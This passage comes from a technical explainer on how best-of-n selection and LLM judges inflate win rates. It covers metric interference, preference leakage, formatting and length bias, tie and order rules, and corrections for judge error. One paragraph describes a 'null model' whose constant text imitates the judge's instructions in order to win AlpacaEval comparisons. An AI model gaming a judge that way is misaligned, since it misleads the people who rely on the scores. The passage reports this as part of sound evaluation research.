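| MetricX | **0.66** | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | **89.9** | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | **85.5** | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | **87.4** | 55.3 |
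| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | **58.6** |

On every metric, the translations selected with that metric scored best. For CometKiwi23-XXL, a quality-estimation metric, this follows from the definition of best-of-n. For the reference-based metrics, it is an empirical finding, because the human references used for evaluation were not used for selection.

Selecting with a related metric also produced part of the gain. Selecting with XCOMET-XXL raised the XCOMET-XXL score by 7.6 points. Selecting with CometKiwi23-XXL, from the same family, raised it by 4.3, and selecting with chrF, which counts matching character sequences, raised it by only 0.3. Similarly, selecting with the related metric MetricX-QE improved the MetricX score about three quarters as much as selecting with MetricX itself.

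To see how much of the measured improvement was real, Kovacs and colleagues had human raters mark the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Selecting with a single metric generally brought no improvement over greedy translation. In four cases the result was significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese to English and MetricX-QE for English to Malayalam, although other neural metrics scored these translations as significantly better. There was a warning sign in the automatic scores averaged over all languages, where COMET22 and chrF scored the MetricX-QE selections below greedy translation, while three other metrics in the table scored them above it.

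The selected translations often read better but were less accurate. On Chinese user reviews, selecting with MetricX lowered the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one example, a seller says that an item has not been shipped yet, but MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the item is out of stock. CometKiwi23-XXL, which is in the same family as XCOMET-XXL, scored this translation well below the greedy one, so metrics in the same family don't always make the same errors.

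Selection may still have helped, despite these results. A greedy translation is usually better than a random sample from the same model, so a selector could do much better than random choice and still only match the greedy baseline.

### Interference from neural metrics and language-model judges

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem metric interference: using the same or a related metric both to improve a system and to evaluate it. They drew 20 translations per text from Tower-v2-7B, a language model built for translation, and used MBR selection. For English to Chinese, the results were:

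| Selected with | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET | **88.38** | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | **74.33** | **1.29** | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 | **43.45** |

COMET and BLEURT are both neural metrics, but on one language pair each score fell slightly when the other metric made the selection. The neural metrics agreed with each other on the other three pairs.

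Pombal and colleagues repeated the test for Chinese to English with two language models built to grade text, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore (for both, higher is better):

| Selected with | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy) | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| Prometheus 2 | **4.06** | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | **−4.86** | 81.00 | 47.24 |
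| COMET | 3.58 | −5.83 | **82.32** | 48.87 |

Selecting translations with Prometheus 2 raised their Prometheus 2 grade by 0.52, while selecting with InstructScore raised it by 0.12. The InstructScore grade rose by 1.21 when InstructScore made the selection and by 0.08 when Prometheus 2 did. Most of each grader's gain therefore disappeared when the other grader judged the same translations, and COMET and chrF scores both fell.

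The researchers then tried to improve on the 7B model's greedy output in two ways, by using a model ten times larger, which involves no metric, and by selecting with COMET. With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of the translations. With selection, they did so for about 63%, and there were many more translations where COMET rose and chrF fell. Where chrF didn't change, COMET still rose by almost two points on average. This alone doesn't prove that COMET was wrong, because a good translation can score low on chrF if its wording differs from the reference. But the researchers found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual translation competition. A Tower system that selected with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to people.

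### A case where people confirmed the gain

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, used plain best-of-n, with CometKiwi22 as the selector and up to 1,024 candidates from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Four bilingual annotators rated English to Japanese translations on 50 passages for each model size:

| Model size (parameters) | Human rating, n = 1 | Human rating, n = 1,024 | Gain |
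|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The sample is small, but all five gains are positive and some are very large. The baseline probably explains much of the difference from Kovacs and colleagues' results. Tan and colleagues compared the selected translation with a single random sample at temperature 1, which leaves far more room for improvement than a greedy translation does. Their smaller models also often translated poorly.

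A related judge may still have exaggerated the gain. On English to Chinese, XCOMET, a relative of the selector, scored the 3-billion-parameter model with 1,024 candidates slightly above a single translation from the 72-billion-parameter model (77.7 against 77.3). Remedy, another neural metric, scored it lower, at 65.8 against 67.3. In the human ratings for English to Japanese, the small model was 7 points behind the large one. This evidence is only suggestive because the human ratings cover a different language pair.

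For English to Icelandic, all neural metrics rose steadily with n, but the texts selected from several models often contained words from other languages, such as Chinese. BLEU and chrF++, which count overlap with the reference, fell for every model except the largest. But lower overlap doesn't prove that quality fell. On the high-resource languages, which included Japanese, the overlap scores also slipped at large n, while the Japanese ratings rose. Such a disagreement is a reason to have people read the texts, but it doesn't show which metric is right.

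### How two scorers come to share errors

Two scorers can be related in several ways. They may have been trained on the same preference data, or start from the same base model. One may have been trained on the other's labels, as when a developer trains a reward model on verdicts from GPT-4 and then uses GPT-4 as the judge. Or they may have no common origin but both score long or heavily formatted answers higher.

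In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how much a judge favours a model trained on text from that judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of the same small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the students in pairs. For a pair of judges, the leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate the two judges give that student. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

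With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The measure compares judges with each other and not with people, so two judges that both overrate the same student would score zero. GPT-4o and Llama may therefore be biased despite their near-zero score.

For the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely each judge was related to the model that supplied the training answers:

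| Relation between the judge and the source of the answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These numbers can't be carried over to best-of-n. The students had learned to imitate the judge's own writing, whereas a selector only picks among texts that another model wrote. In the closest test, the large models only labelled which of two responses was better, and the students learned from these labels through DPO. The leakage score was then only 5.2%. But the judge's preferences influenced those students indirectly, through training, while a selector applies its preferences directly to every pool. Pombal and colleagues found stronger interference from selection than from using a metric to filter training data. The study is therefore better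 evidence about which models share preferences than about how much a best-of-n win rate is inflated.

Style and format explain part of the leakage. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the format lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. Since all three rewrites lowered the score by similar amounts, some of the effect may come from the rewriting itself, which makes both students' answers sound like the rewriting model.

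Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested format more directly. They took responses with a feature such as bold text, removed only that feature, and checked which version each scorer preferred. With 200 pairs per feature, a scorer that ignores format should prefer the formatted version 50% of the time:

| Scorer | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
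| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Five of these six scorers strongly favour bold text, but they disagree about emojis. An evaluator could select with ArmoRM, judge with GPT-4 Turbo, and still count bold text as an improvement. Suppose half of a model's responses use bold text and all are equally good. A selector that always takes a bold response when there is one finds one in 15 out of 16 pools of four. If the judge prefers bold over plain text 90% of the time and is otherwise indifferent, the selected response beats a fresh one

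15/16 × 0.70 + 1/16 × 0.30 = 67.5%

of the time, without being any better. If every candidate used bold text, the shared taste would have no effect.

A small amount of shared training data can give two scorers the same preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 71,600 comparisons from which they had removed all responses with bold text or lists. It preferred lists 51% of the time. After they added about 100 pairs (0.14% of the data) in which the version with a list always won, this rose to 71.5%.

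Judges can also favor longer responses. In comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the responses that people preferred averaged 192 words and the others 160. In the AlpacaEval data, where GPT-4 is the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. These figures alone don't prove a bias, since longer answers may also be better. Length-controlled win rates are meant to separate length from quality. Zhang and colleagues name best-of-n among the methods that can exploit such preferences, but the effect on a given evaluation depends on how much the candidates in each pool differ in length and format.

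### Choosing an independent judge

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from another model family. Li and colleagues' results support this, because the leakage score fell as the models became less closely related. But judges from different developers can still share errors, such as the near-universal preference for bold text.

A second remedy is to use several judges. Verga and colleagues (2024) proposed a panel of language models to reduce each model's bias towards its own output. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the judges, but not errors they all share with the selector. In the example with 16 candidates and an error correlation of 0.67, one judge's score for the selected response rises by 1.32 standard deviations on average, and 0.88 of that comes from shared errors. With five such judges, the average score would rise by the same 1.32, so the panel would make the estimate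 more precise without reducing its bias. A useful panel needs different kinds of scorer, such as a neural metric, a word-overlap metric and a correctness check.

Pombal and colleagues instead try to correct the interfering metric. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET's score from other metrics, using translations by systems that did not select with COMET. At evaluation, the predicted score replaces the real one. MintAdjust's agreement with human rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.8278 on comparisons involving the affected Tower system, against 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. Among the best systems the gap was wider but still small, at 0.685 against 0.678. Other single metrics, including MetricX at 0.822, did no better than COMET.

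Selecting with an ensemble changes which responses are chosen as well as their scores. Kovacs and colleagues ranked all 128 candidates by each of a set of metrics and returned the one with the best average rank. This was the only approach in their study that clearly worked in human evaluation. The best ensemble was significantly better than greedy translation overall, and came first in every language pair except English to Hindi. Because the metrics have different faults, a response is less likely to win through one metric's error. However, a metric used in the selector can no longer serve as an independent judge.

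Human ratings on a subset of prompts can correct the judge's average. The evaluator takes the judge's win rate on all the prompts and adds the average difference between the human and automatic verdicts on the subset. Suppose the judge's win rate is 75% on 2,000 prompts, and on 200 others it is 76% while the human win rate is 64%. The corrected win rate is 75 − 12 = 63%. This estimate is more precise than the 200 human verdicts alone only if the judge and the people agree often enough. If they disagree on 15% of the prompts, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the human verdicts alone. If they disagree on 30%, it is about 3.9, so the human verdicts alone are more precise. Li and colleagues found that adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a held-out human-labelled set reduced their measure of its bias towards related models from 17.8 to 7.3, while asking it to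 avoid the bias did not help.

The last remedy is to report the gain over random selection from the same pool, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* does with its two outside judges. This cancels out any general bias a judge has toward the language model's writing. It also separates the effect of selection from the difference between greedy and random output that complicates the translation studies. It does not remove errors that the judges share with the selector, but these matter less for the paper's main purpose, which is to compare ways of choosing the response pairs that people label. If the resulting selectors share errors with the judges to a similar degree, their order may be right even when all the measured gains are too large.

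### When agreement reflects quality

Two scorers that both measure quality well should agree, so agreement alone isn't evidence of bias. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their scores should equal the product of their correlations with quality. Two scorers that each correlate with quality at 0.8 should therefore correlate with each other at 0.64. If each correlates with quality at only 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.25, and an observed 0.64 would mean that their errors correlate at (0.64 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.52.

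Pombal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations. If quality alone explained this, each metric would need a correlation of about 0.87 with quality. In Kovacs and colleagues' data, the rank correlations of COMET22 and BLEURT with human scores never exceeded 0.29. The two studies used different data and measures, and noisy human ratings lower such correlations, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two metrics share many errors. Some of those errors may only concern which source texts are hard to translate, so an evaluator should calculate the correlations between the two metrics, and between each metric and human scores, within pools.

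A more direct test is to have people and the judge rate the same responses, some picked by the selector and some at random. The evaluator also needs both sets of ratings for a comparison in which quality improved without the selector, such as a larger model against a smaller one. If the judge's score rises by two points for each point of human rating in that comparison, but by five under selection, the excess comes from errors the judge shares with the selector.

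Whether a preference for formatting is an error depends on what counts as quality. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous of two correct solutions to a trigonometry problem, but switched to the other when bold text was added to it. The switch may be a sound judgement if the aim is an answer that readers can scan easily, but it is an error if the aim is rigorous mathematics, and a selector with the same preference would repeat it.

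## How ties, order, length and baseline change a reported win rate

A published win rate is computed from a judge's verdicts, one for each prompt. The evaluator decides how much a tie counts, what to do when the verdict depends on which response came first, whether to adjust for length, and how to allow for the judge's mistakes. Any of these decisions can change the win rate by more than best-of-n selection did.

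### How much a tie counts

Take again the model that produces a good response half the time and a bad one otherwise, with a pass/fail test as both selector and judge. Best-of-4 passes 15/16 of the time, and the baseline, one fresh sample, passes half the time. The selected response therefore wins with probability 15/32 and loses with probability 1/32, and the remaining 16/32 are ties. The tie rule then determines the result:

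| A tie counts as | Win rate of best-of-4 | Win rate of a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| A loss | 47% | 25% |
| Half a win | 72% | 50% |
| Nothing (dropped) | 94% | 50% |

If ties count as losses, best-of-4 appears slightly worse than its baseline, although it loses only one comparison in 32. The break-even win rate under this rule is 25% here, not 50%.

Half credit has a simple meaning with a pass/fail judge. The share of wins minus the share of losses always equals the difference between the two pass rates, so

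win rate = ½ + ½ · (system's pass rate − baseline's pass rate).

If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 50% plus half the gap between the percentages of wins and losses, so a gap of 43.75 points gives a win rate of about 71.9%. Dropping ties can greatly exaggerate small differences. If a system passes 99% of the time and its baseline passes 98%, independently of each other, the system wins about 2% of comparisons, loses about 1% and ties the rest. Its win rate is 67% without the ties and 50.5% with half credit for them.

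The rule for scoring ties can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one system wins 40% of its comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40%, while another wins 30%, ties 50% and loses 20%. The first system leads by 40% to 30% if ties count as losses, but the second leads by 55% to 50% if each tie counts as half a win. Publishing the wins, ties and losses separately lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

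Recent papers score ties differently. *LaoBench* (Gao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, counts a tie as half a win. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's wins by all comparisons with a consistent verdict. This formula apparently leaves ties in the denominator, so a tie counts as a loss for both sides.

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let the judge choose among five verdicts, from "significantly better" to "significantly worse", worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Large differences therefore count more than small ones. A system that is slightly better on 60% of prompts and significantly worse on the rest has an ordinary win rate of 60%, but a graded score of 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%. The researchers rank the systems with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that has an extra parameter for ties.

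Their leaderboard also lists the share of matches each of its 16 entries won, and these shares average 42%. If all entries played equally often, counting each tie as half a win would make the average exactly 50%. The column therefore seems to give no credit for ties, which would mean about 16% of the matches had no winner.

### Which response comes first

Like a pairwise selector, a judge may favour a response for its position in the prompt. Suppose that on 40 of 100 prompts the judge prefers the system's response in either position, on 20 it prefers the baseline's in either position, and on the other 40 it picks whichever comes first:

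| Procedure | Reported win rate |
|---|---|
| System's response always first | 80% |
| System's response always second | 40% |
| Random order, one verdict per prompt | 60% on average |
| Both orders, verdicts averaged | 60% |
| Both orders, inconsistent verdicts dropped | 67% |
| Both orders, inconsistent verdicts counted as losses | 40% |

Randomizing the order removes the bias on average, but the winner on each of the 40 undecided prompts is then random, which adds a standard error of about three points. Judging each pair in both orders removes this noise but requires twice as many judgments.

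When a verdict changes with the order of the responses, the comparison is in effect a tie, so the win rate again depends on how ties are counted. Gao and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues average the two verdicts, which amounts to half credit. Huo and colleagues discard inconsistent comparisons but keep the ties that the judge declares. Verdicts mostly change on close comparisons, so discarding the inconsistent ones leaves the prompts with clearer differences. Two systems tested on the same prompts can therefore have win rates computed on different subsets.

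Averaging over both orders doesn't fully correct for a judge's position bias. Suppose that without the bias, the judge would prefer the system's response 73% of the time, which is a lead of one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. Suppose also that coming first adds two points. The judge then prefers the system's response 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. The average is 61%, which understates the judge's real preference. An evaluator should also report how often the two orders disagree.

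### Instructions that remove a bias

Evaluators also try to remove biases by instruction, for example by telling the judge to ignore formatting. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested what else such instructions change, studying a preference for answers that display sources, citation markers or retrieved text. In one test, the two answers had the same content and only one had these additions. When simply asked to pick the better answer, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

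The researchers then tried increasingly strict prompts, from a warning about citations to a prompt that required a tie unless strict conditions were met. The strictest prompt removed the preference for citations. The judges still rejected plainly wrong answers with at least 93.0% accuracy.

The drawback appeared on a third kind of pair, where both answers reached the correct conclusion but the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary reasoning step. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs. With a prompt that told the judge to put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and nearly all their other verdicts were ties. With the strictest prompt, both judges' rates fell to between 11% and 15%, and GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2.0% of the time.

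Suppose a system gave the more complete answer on every prompt, and GPT-5.5 judged it with the strictest judging prompt. The judge would pick the system 2% of the time and declare a tie otherwise. The reported win rate would be 2% if ties count as losses, 51% if they count as half a win, and 100% if they are excluded. The strictest prompt is deliberately extreme, so the results for the correctness-first prompt are more relevant in practice. Claude's verdicts under that prompt would give the system a win rate of about 86%, counting ties as half a win.

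A judge's tie can be correct. Zhao and colleagues distinguish correct ties between equivalent answers from ties on close cases, where people also see no clear winner, and ties where people can see a difference. At least one annotator saw a tie on 96% of the 100 close cases they included. The judges also declared ties on 96% to 100% of these pairs under the intermediate prompts. To separate harmful ties from correct ones, an evaluator needs people to compare some of the pairs.

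The third kind of tie matters for best-of-n because candidates from one model often reach the same conclusion but differ in how well they support it. A judge that ignores these differences will underestimate a selector that picks the more complete answers.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost differences by splitting the judge's work into two calls. The first call records each answer's conclusion, supporting steps and any gaps, but leaves out the citations. The second compares these records. The three commercial judges then chose the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time, at 5.3 to 5.9 times the cost of a single call. The test was unusually favourable to this method because the researchers had made the worse answers by removing or weakening a step, and the first call lists missing steps.

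### Length-controlled win rates

Longer responses often win, and a selector may favour them too. The best-known adjustment comes from Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval uses 805 prompts and a GPT-4 model as judge, and in version 2.0 the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the verdicts on each system:

log-odds that the judge prefers the system = a + b · tanh(d/s) + c · gₓ.

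Here a is the system's general lead over the baseline, d is how much longer its response is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these length differences. The term gₓ is the difficulty of prompt x, and c is how much the system's lead depends on difficulty. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a very large difference in length counts hardly more than a large one. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all prompts with the length term set to zero.

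Suppose a system is as good as the baseline, with a = 0 and c = 0, but each of its responses is one standard deviation longer and b = 1. The log-odds of winning are tanh(1) = 0.76, which gives a raw win rate of 68%. Without the length term, the win rate is 50%.

Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose and compared the results with its normal responses. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena across systems from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena now offers a similar adjustment for its human votes that also accounts for headers, lists and bold text.

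The regression can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the content that the extra length adds. In the pool of A to D, the longest response is also the most helpful. If this is common, a selector that picks helpful responses will also pick long ones, and the adjustment will remove part of a real gain. If nearly all of a system's responses are longer than the baseline's by a similar amount, the data provide little information for separating a from b. Dubois and colleagues shrink b towards zero, partly so that a developer can't raise the adjusted score by cutting responses short.

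Length control also does nothing against a response written to manipulate the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that returns the same irrelevant text to every prompt. The text imitates the structure of the judge's instructions, so the judge treats it as part of the task and fails to track the real responses. They refined the text by random search on prompts from outside the benchmark. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

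Ordinary best-of-n is unlikely to find a constant answer that fools the judge by accident, because its candidates are a model's normal responses to the prompt. Submitting the same answer to every prompt is still a useful check on an evaluation. If that answer wins more than a few comparisons, the judge's prompt needs repair.

Length-controlled win rates are still used. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training with preference pairs, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Publishing both is good practice because readers can see from a large gap that the result depends heavily on how they regard length.

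### The choice of opponent

The same improvement can appear large against one baseline and small against another. If selection raises a model's responses by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, its win rate against single responses from the same model rises from 50% to 73%. Against an outside model that is three points stronger than a single response, it rises from 5% to 12%. A reader who compares the gains of 23 and 7 percentage points could wrongly conclude that the first improvement was larger. Win rates are most sensitive to improvement near 50%, so a strong baseline is a poor choice for a weak model, as is a single response for best-of-1,000.

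In this example, one could convert one win rate into the other because all the systems lie on one scale. Real systems have different strengths, and then no conversion may exist. Consider three systems and equal numbers of three kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | X | Y | Z |
| Coding | Y | Z | X |
| Writing | Z | X | Y |

A judge can prefer system X to Y on two thirds of the prompts, Y to Z on two thirds, and Z to X on two thirds. With Y as the baseline, X scores 67% and Z scores 33%, so X appears far better than Z, yet Z wins 67% of the time when the two are compared directly. Averaging over prompts can produce this cycle even when the judge makes no mistakes and is consistent on every prompt.

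Judges, like pairwise selectors, can produce cycles on a single prompt. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found such cycles in AlpacaEval, and found that the ranking of models depended on which model was the baseline. When they compared all models with each other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and Kendall's measure of rank agreement rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. These gains are small, so a single baseline ranks very different models roughly correctly. It is less reliable for systems of similar quality, which different versions of best-of-n usually are.

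Zhong and colleagues also compare systems with one another instead of with a single baseline. But a Bradley–Terry model can't represent a cycle. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, all at the same rate, the model gives them equal scores and predicts a 50% win rate for each comparison. Comparing two selectors' responses directly is a safer way to choose between them.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

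A judge's mistakes can raise or lower the win rate even without ties. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), applies a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The paper treats human verdicts as the truth, and the correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of the system's true wins that the judge calls wins, and specificity is the share of its true losses that the judge calls losses.

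Let t be the true win rate and p the one the judge reports. The judge reports a win either because it recognises a true win or because it mistakes a loss for one:

p = t · sensitivity + (1 − t) · (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms with t gives

p = t · (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity,

and solving for t gives the correction:

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

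With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a true win rate of 50% is reported as 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. The correction recovers the true rate, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 50%. The reported rate is too high when the true win rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. A true improvement from 50% to 80% is therefore reported as an improvement from 60% to 78%.

A judge that recognises 90% of the system's wins but only 70% of the baseline's favours the system. If both rates were 80%, a true win rate of 50% would still be measured as 50%, but a true 70% would be measured as 62%. Equal error rates therefore favour neither side but make differences look smaller. If ties are a third outcome, the evaluator needs the probability of each verdict for each true outcome, which takes more human labels to estimate.

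The correction is expensive in precision. The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from pairs that people have also judged, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies every error. The following margins use the formula for the variance from Lee and colleagues where it applies and are otherwise standard calculations. They assume a true win rate of 50%, judge verdicts on 1,000 prompts, and human verdicts on 200 others, half of them wins:

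| Estimate | Centre | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw win rate | 60% | ±3 points |
| Corrected with sensitivity and specificity | 50% | ±10 points |
| Raw rate plus the average difference between human and judge | 50% | ±7 points |
| The 200 human verdicts alone | 50% | ±7 points |

The raw rate has the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. The full correction is less precise than using the 200 human verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both exceed about 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough, although the strongest, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval data, GPT-4.1-mini was. A judge can hardly reach 85% where people disagree with each other as often as Stiennon and colleagues' labelers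 did.

Unlike the simpler difference method, the correction still works when the true win rate changes. Suppose an evaluator measures the judge's errors on ordinary pairs, where the true win rate is 50% and the judge reports 60%. The same judge reports 74.4% for a best-of-n system. Subtracting the ten-point difference gives 64.4%, while the correction gives (0.744 − 0.3)/0.6 = 74%, which is correct if the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

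Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena comparisons that involved six models, including GPT-4, Claude v1 and Vicuna-13B. They treated people's votes as the truth and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They estimated the judge's error rates from a random 10% of the comparisons, applied the correction to the other 90%, and repeated this 100 times. The judge's raw win rate was biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to detect most gains from selection.

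Because the researchers split the comparisons at random, the error rates differed only by chance between the two parts. The test therefore confirms that the method works when its main assumption holds, but doesn't check whether it holds in practice. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if length or style affects the judge differently in the two sets of data.

### Why ordinary error rates fail for selected responses

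Best-of-n selection can change how often the judge makes mistakes. If the judge shares errors with the selector, it will mistake more losses for wins. Selection also changes the quality gap between the two responses, and a judge makes fewer mistakes when the gap is larger.

The Gaussian model of scores and quality shows how badly the correction can fail. Suppose again that the selector and the judge each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. On pairs of ordinary responses, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 67%. The table applies these rates to best-of-16, whose true win rate is 74% (these are original calculations):

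| Correlation between the errors of selector and judge | Reported win rate | "Corrected" win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 87% |
| 0.33 | 74% | 123% |
| 0.67 | 85% | 156% |

The last two rows give win rates above 100%, which is impossible, so the evaluator would at least notice the problem. The result in the first row is plausible but 13 points too high, even though the judge shares no errors with the selector. In the last row, the judge's sensitivity on the selected responses is about 90% and its specificity about 29%, so it correctly labels most real improvements but also labels most failures as improvements.

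Evaluators therefore need human verdicts on responses selected at the same n as the system they are evaluating. They can also estimate separate error rates for short and long responses, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but this only helps with differences they know about. If the human verdicts come from a random sample of the same comparisons, the true win rate is the same in both sets, and the correction loses its main advantage. In the example with 200 labels, the simple difference method was then more precise than the correction.

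### Confidence intervals

An evaluation often has several verdicts per prompt, from different orders, judges or samples. These verdicts are not independent, because a prompt that suits the system tends to produce a win each time. The confidence interval should therefore be calculated with the prompt as the unit of analysis.

The usual way to get a confidence interval for a win rate is the bootstrap. Gao and colleagues use 500 prompts and judge every comparison in both orders with two judges, which gives four verdicts per prompt and 2,000 in total. They average over the judges. For the interval, they draw 500 prompts at random with replacement, keep all the verdicts for each prompt drawn, and recompute the win rate. They repeat this many times and report the range of the middle 95% of results. If all 2,000 verdicts were independent, the margin at a win rate of 50% would be ±2.2 points. If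 the four verdicts on a prompt always agreed, the correct margin would be ±4.4 points, and an evaluator who resampled individual verdicts instead of prompts would report half the true uncertainty.

To compare two pool sizes, the evaluator should use the same resampled prompts for both systems and record the difference in win rate. Suppose best-of-4 wins 65% of 500 comparisons against a set of baseline responses, and best-of-16 wins 74% against the same set. If the two systems' outcomes on a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the nine-point difference is ±4.0 points, compared with ±5.7 if the evaluator treats the results as independent. When resampling prompts for a curve computed from stored responses, the evaluator should keep each prompt's whole pool together.

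The bootstrap fails for win rates near 0% or 100%, which matters for large pools. If a system wins on all 50 prompts, every resample also gives 100%, and the interval has no width. Zhao and colleagues use the Wilson interval in these cases, which runs from 93% to 100% for 50 wins out of 50.

Resampling prompts measures only the uncertainty from having a limited number of them, not the judge's bias. Adding prompts narrows the interval around the same biased value. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 prompts and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the 95% interval around the raw win rate almost never contained the true one, except near the point where the two kinds of error cancel. If an evaluator corrects the win rate with human labels, the bootstrap has to resample those labels as well.
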